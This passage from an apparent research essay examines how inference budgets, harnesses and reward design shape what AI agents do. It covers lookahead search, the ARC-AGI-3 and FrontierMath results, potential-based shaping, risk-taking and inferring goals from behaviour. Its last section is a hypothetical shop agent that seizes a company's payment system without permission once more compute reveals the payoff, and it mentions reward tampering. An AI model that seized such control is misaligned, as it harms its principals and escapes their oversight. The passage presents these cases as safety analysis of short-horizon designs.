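#### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions that require following links in a graph of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They gave each agent a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They used two existing agent designs and four models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

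The agents chose links in four ways. The single-step agent took the link with the best score. Beam search kept eight partial paths, and the lookahead agent simulated two steps. FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, ran 16 simulations up to three steps deep and had a language model score whole paths. It used those scores to rate the possible first links, followed the best one and planned again.

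They also identified "traps", first links that score well but lead away from the answer. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns show the share of correct answers, averaged over the models and agent designs.

| Method | CWQ questions | WebQSP questions | GrailQA questions | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
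| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

Searching more widely made agents more likely to choose a trap as their first link, though they still answered more questions correctly. When Wang and colleagues forced every agent to start with a correct link, the methods performed equally well, so most of the difference between them came from the first choice. LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat single-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth.

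These results show that comparing later consequences helped these agents, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning is greedy. The single-step agent only scores links, so it does not represent a model that is free to reason at length. Its high trap rate is also partly due to the definition of a trap, since an action counts as one only if the agent's score ranks it near the top. The questions also require few links, one or two in WebQSP and usually two to four in CWQ. On GrailQA, lookahead did slightly worse than beam search with all four models in one of the two agent designs.

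FLARE also used more computation per decision, so the table does not compare the methods at equal budgets. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against total tokens. As the budget grew, single-step choice hardly improved, beam search and lookahead soon levelled off, and FLARE kept improving. Much of FLARE's efficiency comes from examining only a few promising links at each node. With LLaMA 8B, it averaged 74.9 per cent using about 21,000 tokens per question. Without this restriction, it needed about 61,000 tokens to do as well.

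The strongest evidence against Wang and colleagues' general claim comes from their own results on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. An agent using ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning and action, succeeded on 61.3 per cent of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 per cent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's explicit search. On 200 tasks, the difference between 77.8 and 77.4 per cent is less than one task. Wang and colleagues class the trained agent as having partial lookahead, which suggests that training can give a model much of the lookahead they say step-by-step reasoning lacks.

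All four models in the main test are also well behind current ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Astra's notes included ordered lists of moves still to make. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote search programs for individual games, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving patrols. These lists and programs are hard to reconcile with a purely greedy policy, though they don't show how many steps ahead Astra usually looks.

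### Matching effort to the task

An agent that can plan also has to judge how much planning a task deserves. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, begin with an agent that has to swap one icon on a web page for another. It rereads the project for several minutes and then changes two lines. They measure this kind of waste as

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

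where the minimum is the cost of the cheapest run that reliably succeeds. The cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

Most of their study involves no language model. They wrote fixed policies by hand and ran them on 121 simulated code edits whose minimum cost averaged 11.7. A policy that read the whole project first always succeeded, at an average cost of 122.9. One that ran a short, fixed search had an average cost of 17.2 but failed on a third of the tasks. A third, which followed up whatever its search found, always succeeded, at an average cost of 22.1.

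Yin and Feng's own policy, E3, estimates how much of the project a task involves, makes the smallest edit that might work, and tests it. If the test fails, E3 widens its search. It succeeded on every task, at an average cost of 18.6. Without the widening step, it succeeded on only 85.1 per cent, because some instructions made a large change sound small. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions, E3's scope estimates were correct 67 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent, but it still succeeded on every task and cost only 8.7 per cent more. A wrong estimate did little harm because the test exposed it and the agent could try again. The same policy would be dangerous where the first attempt could do permanent damage.

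Yin and Feng then gave GPT-4o five edits to a real software library, using three prompts and running each combination three times. The waste was much smaller than in the simulator. Even when told to read everything first, GPT-4o opened only one to four of the library's ten files. Runs with that prompt averaged about 98,600 tokens, compared with 83,900 for plain ReAct and 80,500 for E3. ReAct succeeded in all 15 runs and E3 in 14, and a provider's rate limit stopped the other. E3 used 4 per cent fewer tokens than ReAct, but with so few runs that difference could easily be chance.

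The plain ReAct agent already adjusted its effort, using about 57 times as many tokens on the hardest edit as on the easiest. Much of the increase was unavoidable because the text it had to read was about 47 times longer.

Other researchers have tried to make the adjustment explicit. Yin and Feng cite Ares, a method that sets the reasoning effort for each step and reportedly uses up to 52.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide when planning was worthwhile. They first fine-tuned language models on synthetic examples of planning at some steps and not others, then used reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. Agents did worse at long tasks when they always planned before acting, but never planning also limited them. The trained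 agents needed less experience to learn and achieved more complex goals more consistently. They did better still when they followed plans written by people, so learning when to plan had not made their own plans as good as possible.

Constant planning harms these agents much as it did agents in the Tileworld, where those that kept reconsidering their plans usually scored lower. An agent that replans at every step may abandon a sound plan halfway through. But the Tileworld also changed while the agent thought, which isn't true of every task a language model faces.

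An agent may detect that a task is hard without changing what it does. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites MIRROR, an evaluation of sixteen models, in which models often failed to use the information they had about their own reliability when choosing what to do. The paper proposes a test, not yet run, that would vary the difficulty of tasks, including some impossible ones, and check whether the length of the agent's run changes accordingly.

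### When more reasoning helps

Yin and Feng cite 2024 work on "overthinking", which found that extra reasoning sometimes used more tokens without improving the result and sometimes made the result worse. But an agent that reasons more before each action doesn't necessarily use more computation overall. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 games, tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The score depends on how few actions the agent takes compared with people, and the dollar figures are for the whole set of games.

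| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both harnesses, maximum effort cost the least, probably because Astra chose its moves more carefully and finished in fewer steps, so it had less history to reread. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and ARC Prize does not explain why. In the other harness, maximum effort scored 1.3 points below high effort, but that difference is too small to be evidence of overthinking.

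### One model in two harnesses

The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

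In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories, which is called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same effect.

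An agent can adapt to such a limit by keeping compressed notes. Astra made up a notation and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the next few moves. An agent that cannot keep its reasoning has to use part of its budget to decide what to write down, and it may have to work out again anything it leaves out.

The organisations disagree about which conditions are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended a common harness without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize now publishes results with and without those settings. The Standard harness suits comparing models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness is a better guide to what a customer with access to the provider's settings could get.

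Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### What $300 buys

FrontierMath Erdős shows how much a result can depend on the size of the budget. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agent can use a tool to check its remaining time and tokens.

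Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but at $405 it was too expensive to count. Astra would therefore have solved none with a limit of $200 and three with a limit of $410.

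That solution was possible only because the harness undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards, but Astra had seen the wrong figures while it worked. When it had spent $300, the budget tool showed about $140 still available. An agent that knew its true budget might have given up on a long approach sooner or started writing its formal proof earlier.

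Epoch AI also made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures across all attempts, but says this is not a benchmark score. Those attempts took over $220,000 of computation in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and two others in only one of three attempts. A single attempt is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a problem needs.

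The failures are also hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. An agent that spent its whole $300 budget on one of those 17 without solving it may have searched badly, but it is also possible that no program could have solved it for that amount.

### What would show that an agent is wasteful or bounded-optimal

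To show that an agent is wasteful, an evaluator can find another program that does as well on the same tasks with less computation. For this comparison to be informative, the evaluation has to report:

- the model, harness, tools and settings, because together they make up the program under test;
- everything the agent spent, including on failed attempts, and the limit it was told about;
- how the evaluator chose the tasks, and how much a success is worth compared with the computation;
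- the results of repeated runs at several budgets, since the better program at $300 may be the worse one at $30.

Cost estimates can vary greatly depending on what we count. ARC Prize estimates that a person's attempt at one of its games costs about $12.78 before bonuses if we count the participation fee, but less than a tenth of a cent if we count only the electricity that would power the person's brain.

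The comparison program must also be one that the agent could have run. Yin and Feng's minimum comes from an oracle that is given the list of files that need changing. In the sixteen-path case, such an oracle would find the 20 with one examination. The best program with four free examinations needs 2.5 on average in the cases where it succeeds. If each examination counts as 1, Yin and Feng's formula gives that program a waste of 150 per cent, although no program on the same machine has a better expected payoff. Their formula measures how much the agent could have saved with more information, which is useful to know but isn't always waste. Comparing E3 with the other policies avoids this problem, because none of them is given the answer in advance.

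By this test, discarding Astra's reasoning after each move was wasteful if the person running it could have used the Provider Adapter harness, which gave better results for less money. If the interface did not let them keep the reasoning, the better program was unavailable, and the same behaviour might have been the best possible. An evaluator therefore has to say which parts of the system are fixed before calling any of it wasteful.

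Showing that an agent is bounded-optimal is much harder, because its program must do at least as well as every other program its machine can run. In the sixteen-path case, we can prove this by reasoning about all possible searches. For a language-model agent, evaluators compare only a few models, prompts and harnesses, so the tests described here don't rule out a better program that nobody has tried. OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score without any change to the model, and other changes of that kind may raise it further.

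To show that an agent makes the best possible use of its inference budget, an evaluator would have to show that no program with the same budget does better across a wide range of problems. A perfect score isn't enough, because another program might get the same score with less computation. A fixed list of problems, such as the 68 Erdős conjectures, isn't enough either, because the best program for it may have memorised the proofs. Current benchmarks can at most identify the best agent tested so far at a given budget.

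## Writing objectives for an agent that cannot look far ahead

A designer who cannot give an agent a better search method or more computation at inference may still be able to improve its performance by changing its objective. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward for winning matches that goal exactly, but a program that searches only a few moves ahead will seldom find a win or a loss, so it will score most moves the same. If the designer adds a reward for taking the opponent's queen, the program can often find that reward within its search, even though the designer doesn't care about queens for their own sake.

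### The optimal reward problem

Designers normally use one reward for two jobs, judging the agent and guiding it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. The designer has a score F for the agent's whole history h, and looks for the reward r that leads the agent to the highest score:

r* = argmax over r ∈ R_A of 𝔼[F(h)]

R_A is the set of rewards that agent A can use, and the average covers the environments the agent may face and what may happen in them. The agent tries to maximise r and does not need to know F. Since R_A includes the reward that restates F, the best reward in R_A does at least as well as that one.

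Singh and colleagues think of evolution as the designer, with F as reproductive success. They quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an animal would do best by valuing only its number of descendants if it fully understood the world, but that without this understanding it does better if it also values eating and sex.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where walls turn each row into a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only from the same square. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, averaged here over 200 runs.

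| Reward given to the bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only, which is the designer's goal | 1.1 |
| None, so that the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than a bird given no reward at all. It planned from a model in which food appears where it has appeared before, so it usually got stuck. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave eating a weight of 0.147 and gave a weight of 0.989 to a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action from that square. This kept the bird going round the corridors, and it found worms on the way.

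That bird had a poor model of its world but no limit on how far ahead it could plan. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested short lookahead on the same grid. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it planned, from none to nine. From the worst position, the bird needs to look eight steps ahead to find any reward for eating. With a shorter horizon, it sees no difference between its actions there and moves at random.

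The designer's own reward was already the best one when the bird planned eight or more steps ahead. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At horizons in between, the bonus for neglected actions helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further but was rewarded only for eating. Those two extra steps would multiply the number of evaluations by about 25 in a full search tree with five actions per step.

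Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from having a reward separate from its designer's. They call an agent "boundedly optimal" when its reward and other settings are jointly the best available. This fits Russell and Subramanian's standard, because the reward an agent works from is part of its program. The best program for a given machine may therefore pursue something its designer doesn't ultimately want.

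The best reward depends on what the agent is bad at. In another grid, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room, and it kept entering and leaving on the same side because it predicted that it might come out on the other. With the designer's reward, it ate 0.014 worms per step. When Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where its predictions failed and a temporary bonus for trying new things, it walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, which was almost the best possible. The same reward also worked in a grid where a strong fan blew the bird off course. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary, and two similar grids can't show how widely such a penalty would work.

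#### What the designer pays

Finding a good reward can take far more computation than the agent saves. For an experiment in which an agent had to open boxes to get food, Singh and colleagues simulated the agent's life with each of 54,000 rewards. A designer can justify this if many agents will use the result, or if one agent will use it for a long time. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead adjusts the reward during the agent's life. According to Sorg, the extra computation at each step is proportional to what the agent already uses.

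An agent can also pursue a substitute goal at the expense of the real one. In the box experiment, the best reward gave the agent some credit for opening a box, which it had to do before it could eat. Some other rewards led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but without stopping to eat. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a similar failure called the noisy TV problem. An agent given a bonus for unfamiliar experiences finds a source of endless random change and stays there, neglecting its task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one such agent tends to seek out danger, a behavior researchers have called "dancing with skulls".

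### Additions that leave the best plan unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that cannot change which plan is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based reward shaping. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and gives up the potential of each state it leaves.

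Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so over h steps the additions sum to γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀). If the task ends in a state with zero potential, or continues forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term for the last state disappears. The additions then lower every plan's total by Φ(s₀), so the best plan stays the same.

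Without the deduction for leaving, the added reward can make a worse policy look best. Suppose a delivery robot has 20 steps and earns 10 for reaching its destination, plus 2 each time it arrives at a checkpoint on the way. If the robot steps on and off the checkpoint, it can arrive ten times and earn 20, while going straight to the destination earns only 12. If it also loses 2 whenever it leaves the checkpoint, the loop earns nothing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

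#### What shaping does to a short search

When an agent stops searching after h steps, before the end of the task, γʰΦ(sₕ) remains in its total and differs from plan to plan. The other remaining term, Φ(s₀), is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore chooses as if Φ were its value function for the states where the search stops. This means shaping can completely change a short-sighted planner's choices, even though it doesn't change an ideal planner's.

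For an agent that looks one step ahead, the shaped value of an action is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the true value function, r + γΦ(s′) is the return the agent would get by taking this action and acting optimally afterwards, so the action with the highest shaped value is the best one.

For example, an agent can take 10 now, which ends the task, or set out on a known route that pays nothing at first and 20 at the next step. There is no discounting. Without shaping, a one-step agent takes the 10. The true value is 20 at the start, 20 on the route and 0 once the task is over. With these numbers as potentials, the shaped values are:

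- take the 10: 10 + 0 − 20 = −10
- take the route: 0 + 20 − 20 = 0

The agent now takes the longer route. At the next step, it collects the 20 for a shaped value of 20 + 0 − 20 = 0. With a perfect potential, the best action always has a shaped value of zero, and the value of any other action is negative by the amount the agent loses by taking it.

### The designer has to supply the foresight

With shaping, the designer has to look ahead for the agent, by working out that the route is worth 20 and writing that into the potential. If the designer thinks it is worth only 8, the route's shaped value becomes 0 + 8 − 20 = −12. That is below −10, so the one-step agent takes the 10. Any estimate below 10 reverses the choice. Overestimates can also do harm. If the route is really worth 5 and the designer sets its potential at 20, the agent gives up 10 to get 5.

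An agent that looks two steps ahead still prefers the route despite the estimate of 8. It counts −12 for the first step and 20 + 0 − 8 = 12 for the second, for a total of 0. A bad potential therefore does the most damage to agents that look the least far ahead, because they depend on it most.

In the sixteen-path case, a designer who knows that Right leads to a 20, but not which path ends in it, might give the state after Right a potential of 20, which is correct for an ideal reasoner. A one-step agent would then go Right, give up the sure 10 and have to find the 20 among sixteen paths. Even with time to examine four of them, its expected reward is only 6.25. To make the true value function useful to this agent, the designer must also give each path the correct potential, which requires knowing which one ends in the 20.

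Designers often have to use rough potentials. Ng and colleagues give methods for building them from the distance to the goal or from subgoals. Such potentials can mislead a short search. Suppose a robot's potential rises as its straight-line distance to a charger falls. If a wall stands between them, a robot that looks one step ahead will go up to the wall and stay there.

#### When shaping isn't enough

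Singh and colleagues argue that preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that can't follow it. In the corridor experiment, the bird couldn't see where the worm was. A potential that depends only on the bird's square can't keep the bird exploring, because the gains and losses cancel whenever the bird returns to where it started. The bonus for neglected actions isn't potential-based, and it permanently changes the bird's objective, which helped in this experiment.

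Sorg also compares designed rewards with value functions applied at the edge of the search. A suitable reward can produce any choice that such a value function can, and in several environments, including the board game Othello, the more general rewards worked better. However, a potential is guaranteed not to mislead an agent that can plan to the end. General rewards lack this guarantee, so one that helps today's agent may distract a stronger one. If the agent's inference budget grows, the designer should check whether the old reward still helps.

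#### Shaped incentives for people

Lieder, Chen, Krueger and Griffiths tested the idea on people in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (2019). They attached points to actions so that the immediate reward reflected each action's long-term value. In four increasingly realistic experiments, the points helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less and finish their work on time. The theory predicts this result if people struggle partly because they don't work out distant consequences. However, people who care more about immediate rewards would also respond to the points, so the improvement doesn't show which problem they had.

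The method requires someone to know the long-term values. Researchers can calculate them for a small game whose rules they wrote. Anyone assigning points to tasks in a real career has to estimate those values, and errors in the estimates will mislead the people who follow the points.

### How a short horizon changes risk-taking

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless, even when its reward contains no mistake. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with what can be called a survival budget, a stock of something like money, energy or goodwill that is separate from the agent's inference budget. Gains add to the stock and losses reduce it until it reaches zero, when the task ends and the agent earns nothing more. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so a loss of 100 counts as a loss of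 10 if it only has 10.

In one example, an AI assistant talks to a user with limited patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant has 10 points of goodwill left and expects one more round.

| Action | Possible results | Average with full losses | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
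| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90%: +10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95%: +10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer. Its principal, the person or company it works for, would prefer the moderately detailed one if the principal had to deal with all the consequences of an angry user.

A longer horizon makes the assistant more careful, because a very dissatisfied user would also end all the later rounds. To simplify, let V be the value of continuing the conversation, regardless of how much goodwill is left. The detailed answer is then worth 9 + 0.95V, and asking for more detail is worth 1 + V. Asking is better when V is above 160, which takes at least 23 more rounds at 7 points each. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove the general pattern that agents with a large survival budget choose whatever has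 the highest average reward, while those with a small one tend to take risks when few rounds remain and avoid them when many remain.

#### When the agent and its principal have different horizons

The principal may care about many future rounds while the agent plans for only one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that this can happen because the agent was given a short-term objective or because it lacks the computation to look further ahead. The agent takes the same gamble in both cases, but extra computation would help only in the second. A designer who gives an agent a short-term objective for safety should therefore check what the agent does when its survival budget is low.

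Shaping can correct the mismatch if the designer knows roughly what the future is worth. Suppose continuing the conversation has a potential of 200 and ending it has a potential of 0. With one round remaining, the assistant's shaped values are −1 for the detailed answer, −12 for the moderate answer and 1 for asking, so it asks.

Larger penalties don't work in this model. If the very dissatisfied user subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still count a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward a safe alternative instead. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make asking the best action. Their guarantee that this works requires an available action that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. The conclusion also depends on the cap on losses. If the designer can subtract the full loss from the agent's score when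 the conversation ends, the cap no longer applies, and the assistant compares 7 with 4.5 and gives the moderate answer.

Five language models, now old, were tested on a similar problem. The model starts with $1 and repeatedly chooses between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chance. The game stops if the money runs out. Assuming the best play after the first choice, the expected final amount with three rounds is $6.88 when starting with gold and $6.50 when starting with silver. With ten rounds, it is $10 for gold and $11 for silver.

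Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which all reason before answering, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When the prompt told them to answer at once, they chose silver in the three-round game too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason first, chose silver in both games. In this test, less computation led to the choice that a principal liable for the full $10 loss would want. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as informal, and a few answers can't show how often models behave this way. Their theory assumes agents that plan perfectly within their horizon and know all the probabilities, so it doesn't predict what an agent with a faulty search will do.

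### Inferring an objective from short-sighted behaviour

Designers often try to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. This is harder when the person's planning is limited. Ada, who is patient but looks only one step ahead, chose Left for 4 over Right, which pays 1 at once and 10 at the third step. An observer who assumes that she is patient and sees the whole problem will conclude that she values the last reward at less than 3. An assistant that acts on this conclusion will keep repeating her mistake by choosing Left for her, even if it can see the whole problem itself.

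Ben, who sees all three steps but discounts heavily, made the same choice as Ada. An observer can tell them apart by offering them other choices. Besides raising the last reward, the observer could move the 10 from the third step to the second. Right is then worth 6 to Ben, so he takes it, while Ada still sees only the 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity about a person's rewards, and gives a general framework for explaining those findings.

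#### Modelling the search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers a person's goal while allowing for limited planning. It assumes people search until they have examined a random number of states, carry out a partial plan towards the most promising state they found, and plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The program keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that fit each new action.

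In one test, a player has to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. One player uses a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, without realising that reaching the gem requires two other keys. The player can no longer succeed, but the program still infers that the blue gem was the goal. Many earlier methods have trouble with plans that could never have worked, because they assume that people know the best route to their goal and make occasional mistakes.

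Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals behind ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for the method that assumes random slips. The accuracy results are more mixed. In three of four kinds of problem, the program identified the goal far more often than the random-slip method, partly because that method couldn't finish its calculations. When the researchers gave the random-slip method the observed paths in advance, which made its calculations easier, it was more accurate than the program in all four kinds by the time three-quarters of each path was visible.

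The program needs a complete model of the environment, a short list of possible goals (between 3 and 20 in these tests), and a reasonably accurate model of how the person searches. In a task where players stack lettered blocks to spell a word, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when simulated players judged their progress by a cruder rule than the one in the program's model. On paths made by five real people, it identified the goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the block task. The tests covered people's goals rather than how much they cared about the future, so they don't show that the method could tell Ada from Ben.

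*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much planning each person does. It assumes that people run a step-by-step reasoning procedure and stop after a number of steps that the observer can't see. The method estimates this hidden budget together with the person's goals. In tests on navigation, communication and human chess games, it predicted behaviour as well as or better than models that add random slips to ideal choices. The estimated budgets also made sense, since they were related to measures such as players' skill. But researchers have to choose the reasoning procedure, and if people use a different one, researchers may mistake that difference for one in budget or goals.

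#### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observers cannot avoid such assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. If a person seems to maximise some reward, the behaviour also fits someone who has the opposite reward and minimises it. It also fits someone who wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.

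Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out all the absurd pairs by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, because some of them are about as simple as the sensible one. More observations don't help either. Extra choices separated Ada from Ben because we had assumed that both were trying to get more reward and differed only in patience and lookahead. A person with Ada's rewards reversed, who always picks what looks worst one step ahead, would make the same choices as Ada in every task.

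The result means that support for a guess about what people want has to come partly from assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, though some guesses can still be better than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people search for ways to reach their goals, and Jacob and colleagues assume that people stop a known procedure early. Both assumptions are plausible, and observers can test how well each predicts behaviour. But accurate predictions can't rule out a different combination of goals and assumptions about mistakes that predicts the same behaviour.

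An observer can learn more by changing how far the agent looks ahead. If Ada were a program, the observer could raise her inference budget to let her search two steps further. If she then switched to Right, shallow search would probably explain her earlier choice. If she still chose Left, she might care less about the later reward. With a person, the nearest equivalent is to point out the later consequences and ask whether they would choose differently. In both cases, the observer assumes that a choice made with more foresight is better evidence of what the agent wants.

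## Building a short horizon into the objective

A larger inference budget can help an observer find out what an agent wants. It can also make a well-behaved agent dangerous, because the agent may avoid a harmful plan only while its search is too short to find the plan's benefit.

### Two agents that act alike today

Suppose an agent runs a company's online shop for six days and makes one choice a day. It can do its job, which gives a reward of 5 a day. Or it can start taking control of the company's payment system without permission, which gives no reward for three days and 20 a day after that. Over six days, the total reward is 30 for the job and 60 for the takeover.

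A patient agent gives full weight to all six days, but its budget lets it search only three days ahead, and it has no estimate of what happens after that. A short-term agent can search all six days, but its objective gives no weight to anything more than three days away. Both agents compare 15 with 0, so both do the job.

With two possible actions each day, searching six days ahead takes nine times as many evaluations as searching three. If the company increases the computation budget ninefold, the patient agent compares 30 with 60 and starts the takeover. The short-term agent still compares 15 with 0, however large its budget is.

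A better value function, a more efficient search or a harness that preserves more of the patient agent's reasoning could change its choice, just as a larger budget could. Developers want all of these for ordinary reasons, so limited computation is an unreliable safety property. It keeps the agent from finding its reason to take over without removing that reason, and the agent's behaviour at the old budget gives no warning.

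The short-term objective protects the company only from plans whose rewards come late. If the short-term agent searched more deeply and found a way to seize the payment system in one day, it would do so, because that would be worth 40 rather than 15.

A low discount factor also gives less protection than a cutoff. With a factor of 0.5, a reward twenty steps away keeps about a millionth of its weight, but a reward of 10 million still counts for almost 10. This matters if an agent can tamper with its own reward and make it arbitrarily large.

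### Holtman's short-horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a cutoff of this kind. The design is intended for hypothetical future systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The agent acts in a "learning world", which may be the real world, and learns from observation how its actions change it. At every step, the agent uses this knowledge to build a "planning world", a simulation that starts from the current situation. It works out which policy has the highest expected reward in the simulation, then takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

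An ordinary agent makes its planning world as accurate as it can, but Holtman's agent uses one with a single deliberate inaccuracy: the planning world ends after N steps, although the agent will keep acting indefinitely. The agent builds a new planning world each time it acts, so the end is always N steps away.

This is the same calculation as an N-step search that ignores everything after step N. But the patient shop agent's horizon depends on its computing budget, whereas the designer of Holtman's agent fixes N. Extra computation can therefore improve that agent's plan only within those N steps.

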